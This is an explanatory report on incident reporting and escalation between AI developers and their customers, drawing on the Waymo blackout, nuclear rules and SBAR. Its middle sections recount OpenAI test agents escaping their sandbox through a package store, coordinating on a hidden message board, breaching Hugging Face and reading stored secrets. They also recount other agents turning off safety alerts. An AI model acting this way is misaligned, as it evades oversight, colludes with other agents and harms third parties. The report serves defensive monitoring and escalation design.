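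Responders in this position need an out-of-band channel, one that doesn't depend on the systems involved in the incident. It should have its own accounts and sign-in, because an intruder who controls the company's staff directory may be able to reset the password of every service connected to it. A second chat workspace behind the same company login doesn't qualify. Phones outside the company's control, with a public messaging app, can work if the two companies have exchanged numbers beforehand and people keep the numbers somewhere other than the shared drive.

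Responders should move to this channel as soon as they suspect stolen accounts, since proof may take days. They shouldn't announce the move on the old channel, where the intruder would read about it. Decisions will then be scattered across private phones, so one person should keep a dated log and copy it into the official record once the company's systems are safe again.

Even on an uncompromised channel, people need to know who is speaking. An impostor can fake the name and number on the clerk's screen, and software can imitate a voice from recordings. Calling back on a number from the agreed list works because the impostor usually can't control where the clerk's own call goes, unless they have taken over the employee's phone number.

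Printed sheets of single-use code words are an inexpensive extra way to verify who is on a call. Each authorised person receives a sheet before any incident, and the other company keeps a copy. When the engineer calls, the clerk asks for the next word on the engineer's sheet, the engineer asks for the next word on the clerk's, and both cross the words out. Anyone who overhears the call can't reuse those words. For an irreversible step, such as deleting data, a second authorised person at the developer should confirm the instruction over a different channel.

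These checks should not delay a stop, and their strictness should depend on how much harm a false request could do. If a stranger tricks the clerk into switching off the agent, the wholesaler loses an hour of automatic address corrections, but the damage may be permanent if she is tricked into restarting it or sending customer records to a fake engineer.

### When too many people call at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion in some cases. Waymo had introduced the check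 as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet.

City officials gave a harsher account at a hearing in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled for at least two minutes and that one 911 dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) found that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Transport Topics (2025) describes a passenger who waited in a motionless car for the overwhelmed support line, then gave up and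 walked home.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the emergency hotline, according to SFCTA's summary. The cars and the dispatchers nominally had separate lines to the company, but the surge affected both, much as Rogers' repair crews had lost phone service along with its customers.

Waymo's remote staffing leaves little slack for a citywide emergency. In early 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even fewer people could move a stopped vehicle. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a US-based Event Response Team could do so. Waymo's director of product management told the hearing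 that the company can add remote assistance when demand grows, but a colleague could not say how many staff it had added for surges.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the stoppage an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), some of the stalled cars were also blocking one another, so somebody had to free them in the right order, which is hard if remote staff handle each car as a separate case.

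Waits of this kind grow suddenly. To illustrate with invented numbers, not Waymo's, suppose ten staff handle requests that take two minutes each, so together they finish five a minute. While four requests arrive each minute, callers wait less than half a minute on average. If 15 then arrive each minute for 20 minutes, the staff finish 100 of the 300 requests, leaving 200 in the queue. Someone who calls at that moment waits 40 minutes. When demand falls back to four a minute, the queue shrinks by only one request a minute and takes 200 minutes to clear.

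Twenty staff would have had a backlog of 100 at the end of the same surge and would have cleared it in about 17 minutes. But few companies will pay ten extra people to be on standby for blackouts, so it makes sense to reduce the number of requests first. Waymo's software update gives its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Its decision to suspend service that evening also took cars out of the queue.

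A developer faces the same surge when a faulty release reaches many customers at once and they call to ask whether the model has changed. A notice on a status page hosted on separate servers can answer most of them. The developer can also train staff from other teams to take the first details of a problem, which keeps a few people free for surges. On the wholesaler's side, a single alert listing forty damaged records is more useful than a separate alert for each.

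Urgent calls also need a way past the queue. In the invented example, the ten staff together finish a request every 12 seconds on average, so an urgent caller who goes to the next free person waits only seconds, even with 200 others in line. Waymo told the hearing that it had set up a form of triage, increased training for the people who answer its emergency hotline, and made sure that a line would always be open during large events. Priority works only while few callers have it, and if a developer lets every customer mark its problem as critical, the priority queue will soon be slow too.

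### When answers come late

In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey's staff asked seven robotaxi companies how long a signal takes to travel between a car and a remote assistant, and published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All the delays below are one-way.

| Company | Disclosed delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US staff, 250 to staff overseas | Not in the report |
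| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not in the report |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to assistant, 80 back | Not in the report |
| Zoox | Not in the report | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

At 25 miles an hour, a car travels almost three metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote assistant always sees the street slightly late. In its report, Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these assistants only advise the car's software, and the office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for advice. All seven companies gave assurances that their software would ignore dangerous guidance. Markey's office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.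 The report lists delay as one of several possible explanations for that error, but gives no evidence for any of them.

In most incidents, these delays matter far less than the wait for a person. The dispatcher in San Francisco spent 53 minutes on hold, more than 12,000 times as long as Waymo's 250 milliseconds. A company that advertises a fast connection should also be able to tell customers how soon someone will look at the screen.

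The best evidence on conversations with long delays comes from spaceflight. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so NASA has run simulated missions in which crews and ground staff hear each other after a delay. *Delayed voice communication* (Love and Reagan, 2013) describes several of them. People lost track of the order of the conversation and of which messages had reached the other side. They also talked over incoming messages and reacted slowly when the situation changed. A delay of 50 seconds was as difficult as one of 300 seconds.

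It helped when the teams sent longer messages less often, opened with a call to alert the listener, acknowledged receipt, and kept careful records of times. Some simulations added text to voice. Text left a record and could go to selected people only, but drivers and spacewalkers had no attention to spare for reading it. Love and Reagan still found delayed voice communication difficult, even with all these aids.

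In a later experiment with a real crew, Kintz and colleagues (2016) had three astronauts on the International Space Station and 18 support staff carry out tasks with and without a 50-second communication delay each way. With the delay, participants reported worse communication, lower crew wellbeing, and more stress and frustration. Interviews suggested that the delay did most harm when a task needed a lot of talking or gave the crew little autonomy. Three astronauts are a very small sample, and the measurements were self-reports.

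A wholesaler that exchanges messages with an engineer in another time zone is in a milder form of the same position. Its clerk could number each message, give the time and time zone, and state the last message she has read. She would then put her question and add what she will do if no answer comes by a given time. For example: "Message 4, 10:42 London time. I have read your messages up to 3. Did the model version change this morning? If I hear nothing by 11:15, we will correct addresses by hand for the rest of the day." The deadline means that silence no longer holds up the work, provided that the action she announces is one she may take alone. While the agent is still doing damage, she should stop it first and write afterwards. (What evidence should travel with the message is a separate matter.)

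### Sites with no connection

When a deployer keeps its AI system off outside networks, the developer can do most of its useful work before delivery. Besides the earlier version stored on site, the developer can supply offline instructions and a list of known failures. A set of test questions with the system's answers at delivery is especially valuable, because operators can run it during an incident to see whether the behaviour has changed.

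During the incident, the developer can still help by telephone if the site has one. Its engineers can run an identical copy of the system at their office and try the inputs that the operator describes. At a classified site, the operator may be allowed to describe them only to someone with the right security clearance, so the contract should name such an expert and a line on which the two may talk. The developer can also send a person, or a corrected version of the system on a physical disk. The correction should carry a digital signature, a code that only the developer can produce and that the site can check without a network.

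The developer cannot confirm remotely that an attempt to stop the AI system has worked, and it may not even learn that there has been an incident. If its nearest cleared expert needs nine hours to reach the site, the operators must be able to manage on their own for that long. Rogers faced this kind of delay when its engineers had to travel to the routers.

The developer must also be able to warn operators. If it discovers a dangerous fault at one customer's site, it can't withdraw the faulty version from a disconnected machine at another, so it needs an up-to-date list of people to call at each site. A scheduled call every week or month would show whether the list still works.

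### Two links that the law requires

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned the value of a working communication link from the accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania power plant where a reactor core partly melted on March 28, 1979. The plant's first call to the NRC's regional office, at about 7 a.m., reached an answering service. Two days later, the NRC's chairman complained that he and the state's governor were making decisions like blind men.

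The NRC then required plants to have a dedicated telephone link, the Emergency Notification System, to its operations centre. Under the rules in force in 2025, a plant had to notify the NRC immediately after it notified state or local authorities, and no later than one hour after it declared an emergency. If the link was out of order, the plant had to use a commercial telephone or any other method that would get its report through. It had to keep the line open for as long as the NRC asked, and test its communications with the NRC every month.

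Somebody has to read out the numbers over the telephone, though, while the plant needs attention. In 1991 the commission also began requiring an automatic data link, the Emergency Response Data System, which plants had to switch on within an hour of declaring an alert or anything more serious. It sends the commission readings on the reactor core, the containment building, radioactive releases and the weather every 15 to 60 seconds. The commission can't control the plant through the link. A presidential order of May 2025 told the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, so the exact limits may change.

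California's rules for driverless cars focus on people rather than data. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2024, before the San Francisco blackout. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced detailed regulations on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The parts about emergency response took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

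The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to provide a telephone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and its remote staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice device that lets a nearby official reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. When officials send an electronic message to keep cars out of an emergency area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. These duties apply to cars and other light vehicles that can drive without a human ready to take over.

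| | US nuclear plants (rules as of 2025) | Driverless cars in California (since July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to talk | The plant and the NRC's operations centre | Emergency officials and the company's remote staff |
| Time limit for voice contact | Plant notifies the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency | Remote staff answer within 30 seconds |
| Data over the link | Reactor, containment, radiation and weather readings | The car's location and status |
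| Protection against a lost link | Commercial telephone or any other working method; monthly tests | Monitoring over a redundant network; a plan for what the car does |
| What the remote side can do | Watch and advise | Stop the car, move it, or let an official move it |

A company can meet both of California's time limits before the cars have moved, because it only has to answer the call within 30 seconds and send its instruction within two minutes. The wording also doesn't specify how many simultaneous calls a company must be ready for, although one city's dispatchers alone made 31 calls during the blackout.

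It is unclear how much the person who answers must know. The statute, in the version on FindLaw, requires a human operator with situational awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads", while the DMV's regulation requires staff with situational awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". Someone who can see only one car may be able to move it, but seeing the whole fleet could also help them notice that three others are blocking its way.

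The wholesaler could copy two things from the nuclear rules: the monthly test call, and a data link that shows model versions, settings and error rates once either company declares an incident. It could also copy California's short time limit for reaching a person, with two changes to the wording. The clock should stop only when the clerk is talking to somebody who can see the wholesaler's account and act on it, and the contract should specify how many customers can call at once before the limit no longer applies.

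## Recognising an incident and escalating it

A fast line of communication between two companies helps only if somebody recognises a problem and decides it is serious enough to call about. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people at OpenAI saw several signs of trouble, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. The company's technical report of August 2026 gives enough dates and times to trace each sign to the resulting decision. These people all worked for the same company, and a developer and its customer will find it harder to pass such signs on.

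### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

Many of OpenAI's test environments had no internet access, but agents there could install software through one shared service, Artifactory, a software package store made by JFrog and run by OpenAI. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the team told anyone.

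Agents gained administrator access to the store on June 26, and the alert about network scanning came the next day. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and recognised that the agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They opened a security incident, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route they had found. A rebuilt store was online early on July 6, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

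The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI's chronology lists no further alert until 12:03 on July 19, when a monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving the store's accounts. Responders began stopping the test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

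| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Distance from the first breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw the notes and the disallowed internet access | About 46 days before |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to a test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | 14 days before |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had administrator access to the store | 6 days before |
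| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | 4 days before |
| July 19 | An alert came, and responders began stopping the tests | 8 days after |

About 54 days passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop.

### Where the warnings failed

A warning can fail because nobody receives it, because the recipient doesn't see what it means, because the recipient understands it but isn't authorised to act, or because the people who decide never hear of it. These failures have different remedies, so it matters which of them happened at OpenAI.

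Nobody at OpenAI received a warning during the breach. The company already had monitors that examined its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did not run on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from the technical report that the company's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

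On June 27 people did receive a warning and misjudged it. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the scanning probably seemed less alarming once the responders knew which test was running. OpenAI says the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" when the tests resumed in July. In Endsley's terms, the responders had perceived the facts but failed to project what would come next. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, so this reading is an inference.

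There is little evidence that anyone understood the danger but lacked the authority to stop it. OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone being refused when they asked for a stop, and on July 5 the responders took a shared service offline the same day. But the word "advised" doesn't make clear who would have made the decision on June 27. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it, which suggests that staff did not always know.

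The best-supported failure is that knowledge of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July neither its existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The repair therefore addressed a break-in, not agents helping one another. Rebuilding the store erased the notes only as a side effect, and on July 8 the agents set up a new board in a different form. A leader who had known about the board might have asked for more proof before letting the tests resume.

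The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. One team knew, rather than the whole company, and that difference matters when someone else has to decide what to do. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says that they "should" have. "Should" fits June 27 better, since the responders had already found the message board and the route through the network.

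Staff also have to be willing to report what they see. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI warned in October 2026 that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. A company can reduce the risk that staff stay silent by giving them a way to report concerns to someone outside their own team.

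### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was using a new system to notify security and research staff of alerts from its monitors. The company aimed to send each notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as one about a violated security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

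Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody shows that the alert is mistaken, whereas in June the run continued because nobody had concluded that it was dangerous enough to stop. If the rule had applied on July 19 and the system had paged someone at 12:03, the responders would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, about five hours earlier than they did. Even if the notification had taken its full half hour, they would have paused by 13:03, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

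The rule might not have helped on June 27. The scanning had happened, so the alert was not false, but the responders could explain it. If "we know which test this is" counts as showing that an alert is false, the same people could make the same decision again. A company that copies the rule should therefore define a false alert narrowly, as one where the behaviour did not happen or where the task's written limits allowed it. Somebody must write those limits before the task begins. For ExploitGym, the limits could have allowed agents to attack only the assigned target.

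OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity with newer monitors, which produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

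This is a claim about what would have happened, and OpenAI both made it and tested it. OpenAI had also used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the replay tested them on behaviour they had already been improved to catch. The timing is also unclear. OpenAI's chronology puts agents on the internet more than 76 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face, so the replay probably counted the escape from a later event, perhaps the night of July 9, when an agent took control of the machine around its test environment and then got online. Above all, an alert does not stop an incident by itself. One did reach people on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

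In September 2026, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that should have been closed. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, eleven and a half days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to the stop. One incident can't establish how reliable the monitoring is, though, and the 18 minutes cover only the time until review began. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on October 1.

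The company has continued to extend the system, which now monitors models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, the company called fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems an end goal. By late October, a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, described the system as able to stop affected work automatically when a threat is critical.

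AI agents can also disable the alerts that operators rely on. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a monitoring system. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no satisfying explanation yet. A deployer can guard against this by having a separate system send a harmless test alert every hour and treating a missing one as an alarm.

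### Writing triggers that anyone can check

OpenAI is also developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting around another company's security controls. A responder can look for all of these in the records without first deciding what the agent was trying to do.

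A useful escalation trigger is one that two people looking at the same log would agree on. For a wholesaler whose agent should edit only delivery addresses, "the agent changed a field other than the delivery address" is a good trigger because a clerk can check it in a few seconds. "The agent appears misaligned" is a poor one because people can disagree about whether it is true. A useful trigger also names the action to take and the person to call, so that nobody has to work these out under pressure.

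| What someone can see | Severity | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong address | Low | The clerk corrects it and reports it to the developer by the next working day |
| Ten wrong addresses within an hour, or ten minutes of work on a single email | Medium | The clerk pauses the agent and calls the support line |
| Any change to a field other than the address | High | The clerk cuts the agent's access and calls the emergency line |
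| The agent uses an account nobody gave it, contacts an unlisted outside system, turns off an alert, or keeps working after a stop | Critical | As for high, and both companies' leads join the call within 15 minutes |
| Any of the above again after a repair | One level higher than before | The response for the new level |

The ten-minute limit on a single email is based on OpenAI's findings about stuck agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board. The wholesaler's agent might get stuck in a similar way on an email with no usable address. Ten minutes is a guess that the wholesaler should replace once it knows how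 long the agent usually takes.

An explanation for an incident should go into the log, but it should not lower the severity. The clerk may well be right that Monday's edit to the instructions caused the wrong credit limits, but the agent has still changed a field it should never change.

The last row of the table covers signs that different teams notice separately. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in late May and another saw it on June 27, about 32 days later. If the company had kept one register of unexpected agent behaviour, with a rule that a second sighting within 60 days goes to a leader, the leaders would have heard about the board two weeks before the breach. The rule works only if people describe the behaviour in similar words, so the register should offer a short list of categories as well as space for a free description.

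A decision not to stop should also expire within 24 hours. Whoever makes it can record a name, a reason and a time for somebody else to review it. After June 27, this would have required about seven reviews before the store failed on July 4. Each reviewer would have had more activity to examine than the last, and one who hadn't taken part in the first decision would have had less reason to defend it.

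### Pausing now or waiting for proof

When a responder is unsure whether an alert is real, she has to weigh the loss from an unnecessary pause against the damage that may occur while she investigates. Let C be the loss from pausing for half an hour, D the damage the agent would do in that time if the alert is real, and p the probability that it is real.

If she pauses at once, the company pays C either way. If she waits and the alert turns out to be false, the company pays nothing. If she waits and it turns out to be real, the company suffers D and then has to pause anyway, so it pays D + C. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × (C + D), and pausing is cheaper whenever

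p > C / (C + D).

Suppose that half an hour of correcting addresses by hand costs the wholesaler £60. In that time, a faulty agent could alter 900 records, which would cost £3,600 to check and restore at £4 each. The threshold for pausing is 60 / 3,660, or about 1.6%, so pausing is cheaper even if only one alert in 60 is real.

If the agent also releases orders for refrigerated goods and a pause would spoil £20,000 worth of them, the threshold rises to 20,000 / 23,600, or about 85%, and the clerk should usually investigate first. But the wholesaler can avoid this choice by giving the agent separate credentials for the two jobs. The clerk could then stop it from writing to customer records while it continues to release orders, and a pause would again cost about £60.

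The formula gives the wrong answer if D leaves out other people's losses. In July 2026, OpenAI would have borne the cost of pausing its tests, but much of the damage fell on Hugging Face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs a developer £10,000, and a real incident would cost it £5,000 and another company £500,000. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would pause when the alert was more than 67% likely to be real, but that threshold would fall to about 2% if it counted everyone's. This is a good reason to set the rule in advance instead of leaving the decision to a team with a deadline.

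Estimating p is the hardest part. A company can check how many similar past alerts were real, but a new kind of behaviour has no such history. When the threshold is very low, a rough estimate is enough, because the clerk only has to judge whether the chance is better than about one in 60. OpenAI's rule avoids the estimate for its most severe alerts by treating them as real if they are still unresolved after half an hour. An agent that alters a record every two seconds does too much damage in that time, so the wholesaler should treat high and critical alerts as real immediately.

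### False alarms and tired responders

Low thresholds cause many unnecessary pauses, and people who answer repeated false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Even a very accurate monitor can cause it, because real incidents are so rare that most alarms may still be false.

Suppose a company's agents handle 100,000 tasks a day and one task goes seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 99% of real problems and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless tasks would still produce about 100 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real, so a responder could close every alarm unread and be right about 99% of the time. Checking them all, at half an hour each, would take about 50 hours of staff time a day.

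Running a second check before paging staff greatly reduces false alarms. If it lets through 99% of real problems and 2% of false alarms, staff receive about two false alarms a day, and roughly one alarm in three is real. However, the two checks together miss about 2% of real problems, up from 1% with the first check alone, and could miss considerably more if the same tricks work on both.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes monitoring at OpenAI that follows this pattern. The first layer examines patterns in a model's internal activity and accepts some false alarms so that it misses less. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events in more detail. OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer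 passed as harmless, to estimate how much the first layer misses. Activity from the most advanced training runs and internal coding work goes straight to the second layer.

Each layer adds time. For those runs, the second layer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space, so a long turn could go unchecked for a while. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If the check, the notification and the decision each took a full half hour, the wholesaler's agent could alter 2,700 records in the 90 minutes before it was paused. The September incident went much faster, but a customer shouldn't rely on the developer's monitoring to protect its records.

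Figures from OpenAI's earlier monitoring of coding agents suggest that severe alerts can be rare enough for a strict rule. According to LLMBase's summary, about 1,000 conversations produced moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor also caught every interaction that staff had reported through formal channels. These are the company's own figures, and the monitor may have given no highest-level alerts because it missed the cases that deserved them.

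The objection therefore justifies limiting who gets woken up, and for what, more than it justifies keeping an agent running. If pausing causes little disruption, the software can pause the agent automatically and leave the alert for someone to read in the morning. According to OpenAI's report, its responders investigated the June alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. Nothing in the report suggests that they overlooked the alert because they had too many others.

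A company can also watch for alert fatigue. Each month it could record how many alerts of each kind went out, how many were real, and how long staff took to open them. If staff are taking longer to open alerts, they have probably started to expect false alarms. The company should then narrow the low and medium triggers that never find anything. It should keep the critical triggers even if they have never fired, because they are meant to catch an event that has not happened yet.

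### From the customer to the developer

The wholesaler's clerk can't page the developer's researchers herself. She can contact only the people the contract allows, which at many companies means a support queue. A queue is fine for questions that can wait, but urgent problems should go to the emergency line, because the person answering the queue may not know about last night's model release or have the power to withdraw it.

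Severity should depend on the harm to the customer, not on the support plan it has paid for. Severity should rise if the damage is continuing and the operator can't stop it, if nobody can undo the damage, or if it endangers people or affects outsiders. It should also rise if there is a deadline, such as the wholesaler's at noon, or if the fault has returned after a repair. The clerk can report all this in under a minute, before anyone asks her for a log file.

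The developer should not lower the severity merely because the customer has switched the agent off, since other customers may still be running the same version. Under a sensible rule, the customer sets the initial severity, the developer can raise it alone, and both must agree to lower it. To discourage needless emergency calls, the two companies should review each call afterwards and change the triggers if necessary.

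The developer also needs a rule for escalating reports that look minor individually. Suppose it receives an average of two reports a day, across all customers, of agents changing the wrong field. If the reports are independent, seven or more would arrive by chance on only about one day in 220. The developer could therefore treat seven in a day as an incident, even if every customer had marked its own report as minor. Without such a count, seven support workers might each give the same advice about checking the instructions. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers similarly could not at first tell reports of the serving faults from ordinary complaints.

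In one documented case, OpenAI was itself the customer. It ran Artifactory on its own servers, but only JFrog could repair the product for everyone. Agents first exploited the flaw that gave them administrator access on June 26. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5 and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6, at most about 28 hours later. By then, ten days had passed since the agents first used the flaw and nine since the June alert, and nearly all of that delay came before anyone at OpenAI saw a reason to contact JFrog.

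Prompt contact did not end the danger. By July 8 agents were using a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same product. A supplier that hears only about one flaw will repair that flaw, but if it also hears that AI agents are searching its product for weaknesses, it can look for others and advise the customer to keep the product away from the agents in the meantime. OpenAI reports that it disclosed the vulnerability, but not whether it told JFrog at that point about the agents' wider behaviour. The case suggests that a customer can lose more time recognising an incident than reporting it. It is poor evidence of how quickly an AI developer would answer a small customer, because JFrog sells ordinary software and OpenAI has far more security staff than a wholesaler.

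With written triggers, the clerk would lose much less. At 8:40 on Tuesday she sees a changed credit limit, which is a high-severity event on the wholesaler's list whatever the cause. She cuts the agent's access and calls the emergency line. If the errors return after she undoes her Monday edit and restarts the agent with the developer's agreement, the event becomes critical and both leads have 15 minutes to join the call. If the developer's lead hasn't joined by then, she calls the next contact and keeps the agent off.

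## Reporting the problem and handing over evidence

The engineer who answers the clerk's emergency call has not seen the wrong credit limits and may never have heard of the wholesaler, so at first the engineer has only the clerk's description. Within an hour or so the developer will also want records, some of which are hard to share.

### The first message

The clerk should report what she observed and when, what the agent can still affect, what she has already done, and what she needs by what time. The engineer can use the observation and its time to search the developer's records. What the agent can still affect determines how urgent the call is. If she doesn't say what she has done, the engineer may see the wholesaler's traffic stop at 8:42 and start looking for an outage.

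A hurried message might read like this:

> Hi, your AI has gone wrong and is messing up our customer accounts. It was fine yesterday. I think it's because I changed the instructions on Monday. Can someone look at this urgently?

All of this may be true, but the engineer can't tell which agent she means, what it did to the accounts or whether it is still running. "Urgently" could mean within ten minutes or by the end of the day.

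Hospitals have a format for such calls, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a call about a man who has trouble breathing (situation). He is 54, has chronic lung disease and has suddenly got worse (background). The caller hears no breath sounds on the right and suspects a collapsed lung (assessment), and asks the doctor to come at once (recommendation). The last two parts permit the caller to offer an opinion to someone more senior, which a clerk may also hesitate to do when talking to an engineer.

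In this format, the clerk's message could read:

> Tuesday, 08:45 London time. High severity. Account 4471, address-correction agent. **Situation:** At 08:40 I saw that the agent was changing customers' credit limits. It should change only delivery addresses. I have found 12 wrong limits so far. I cut its access to the customer database at 08:42 and have seen no new changes since. It can still read our mailbox. At 12:00 our order system will block every customer who is over the limit. **Background:** The agent worked properly on Monday. I edited its instructions at 16:30 that day. The first wrong change I have found is from 08:39:12, request ID ending 7f3c. **Assessment:** My edit may be the cause, but I have not tested that. I cannot see whether anything changed on your side. **Recommendation:** Please tell me by 09:00 whether the model version, default settings or built-in instructions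 have changed since Monday morning, and keep your records of our requests. If I hear nothing by then, I will copy the damaged records, restore the limits by hand and leave the agent off.

This takes little more than a minute to read aloud. SBAR has no separate place for what the agent can still affect, because a nurse usually reports on one patient, while an agent may be damaging records that nobody has checked yet. The clerk puts that information under Situation, along with what she has done, and adds a deadline to the Recommendation.

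### What trials of SBAR have found

The evidence that SBAR helps patients is weaker than its popularity suggests. Müller and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, 11 seemed to improve but the studies reported no statistical test, six did not change significantly and one got worse. The reviewers rated nine of the 11 studies as weak.

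The best results came from telephone calls. In one hospital, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions after nurses began using SBAR to report deteriorating patients. The study only compared the periods before and after, so another change may explain the drop. In the one randomised trial, nursing home staff used SBAR to phone doctors about patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Those patients' blood tests were in the target range 4.5% more of the time, but harm from the drug did not fall significantly.

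A newer review, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), found low-certainty evidence that SBAR improves patient safety. One randomised trial in the review tested an extended version of SBAR in seven German intensive care wards, with 1,038 admissions, and found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions. The reviewers were more confident about I-PASS, a handover format in which the receiver finishes by summarising what they have heard. But hospitals introduced I-PASS together with workshops, role-play and observers who gave feedback, so the format may account for only part of the improvement.

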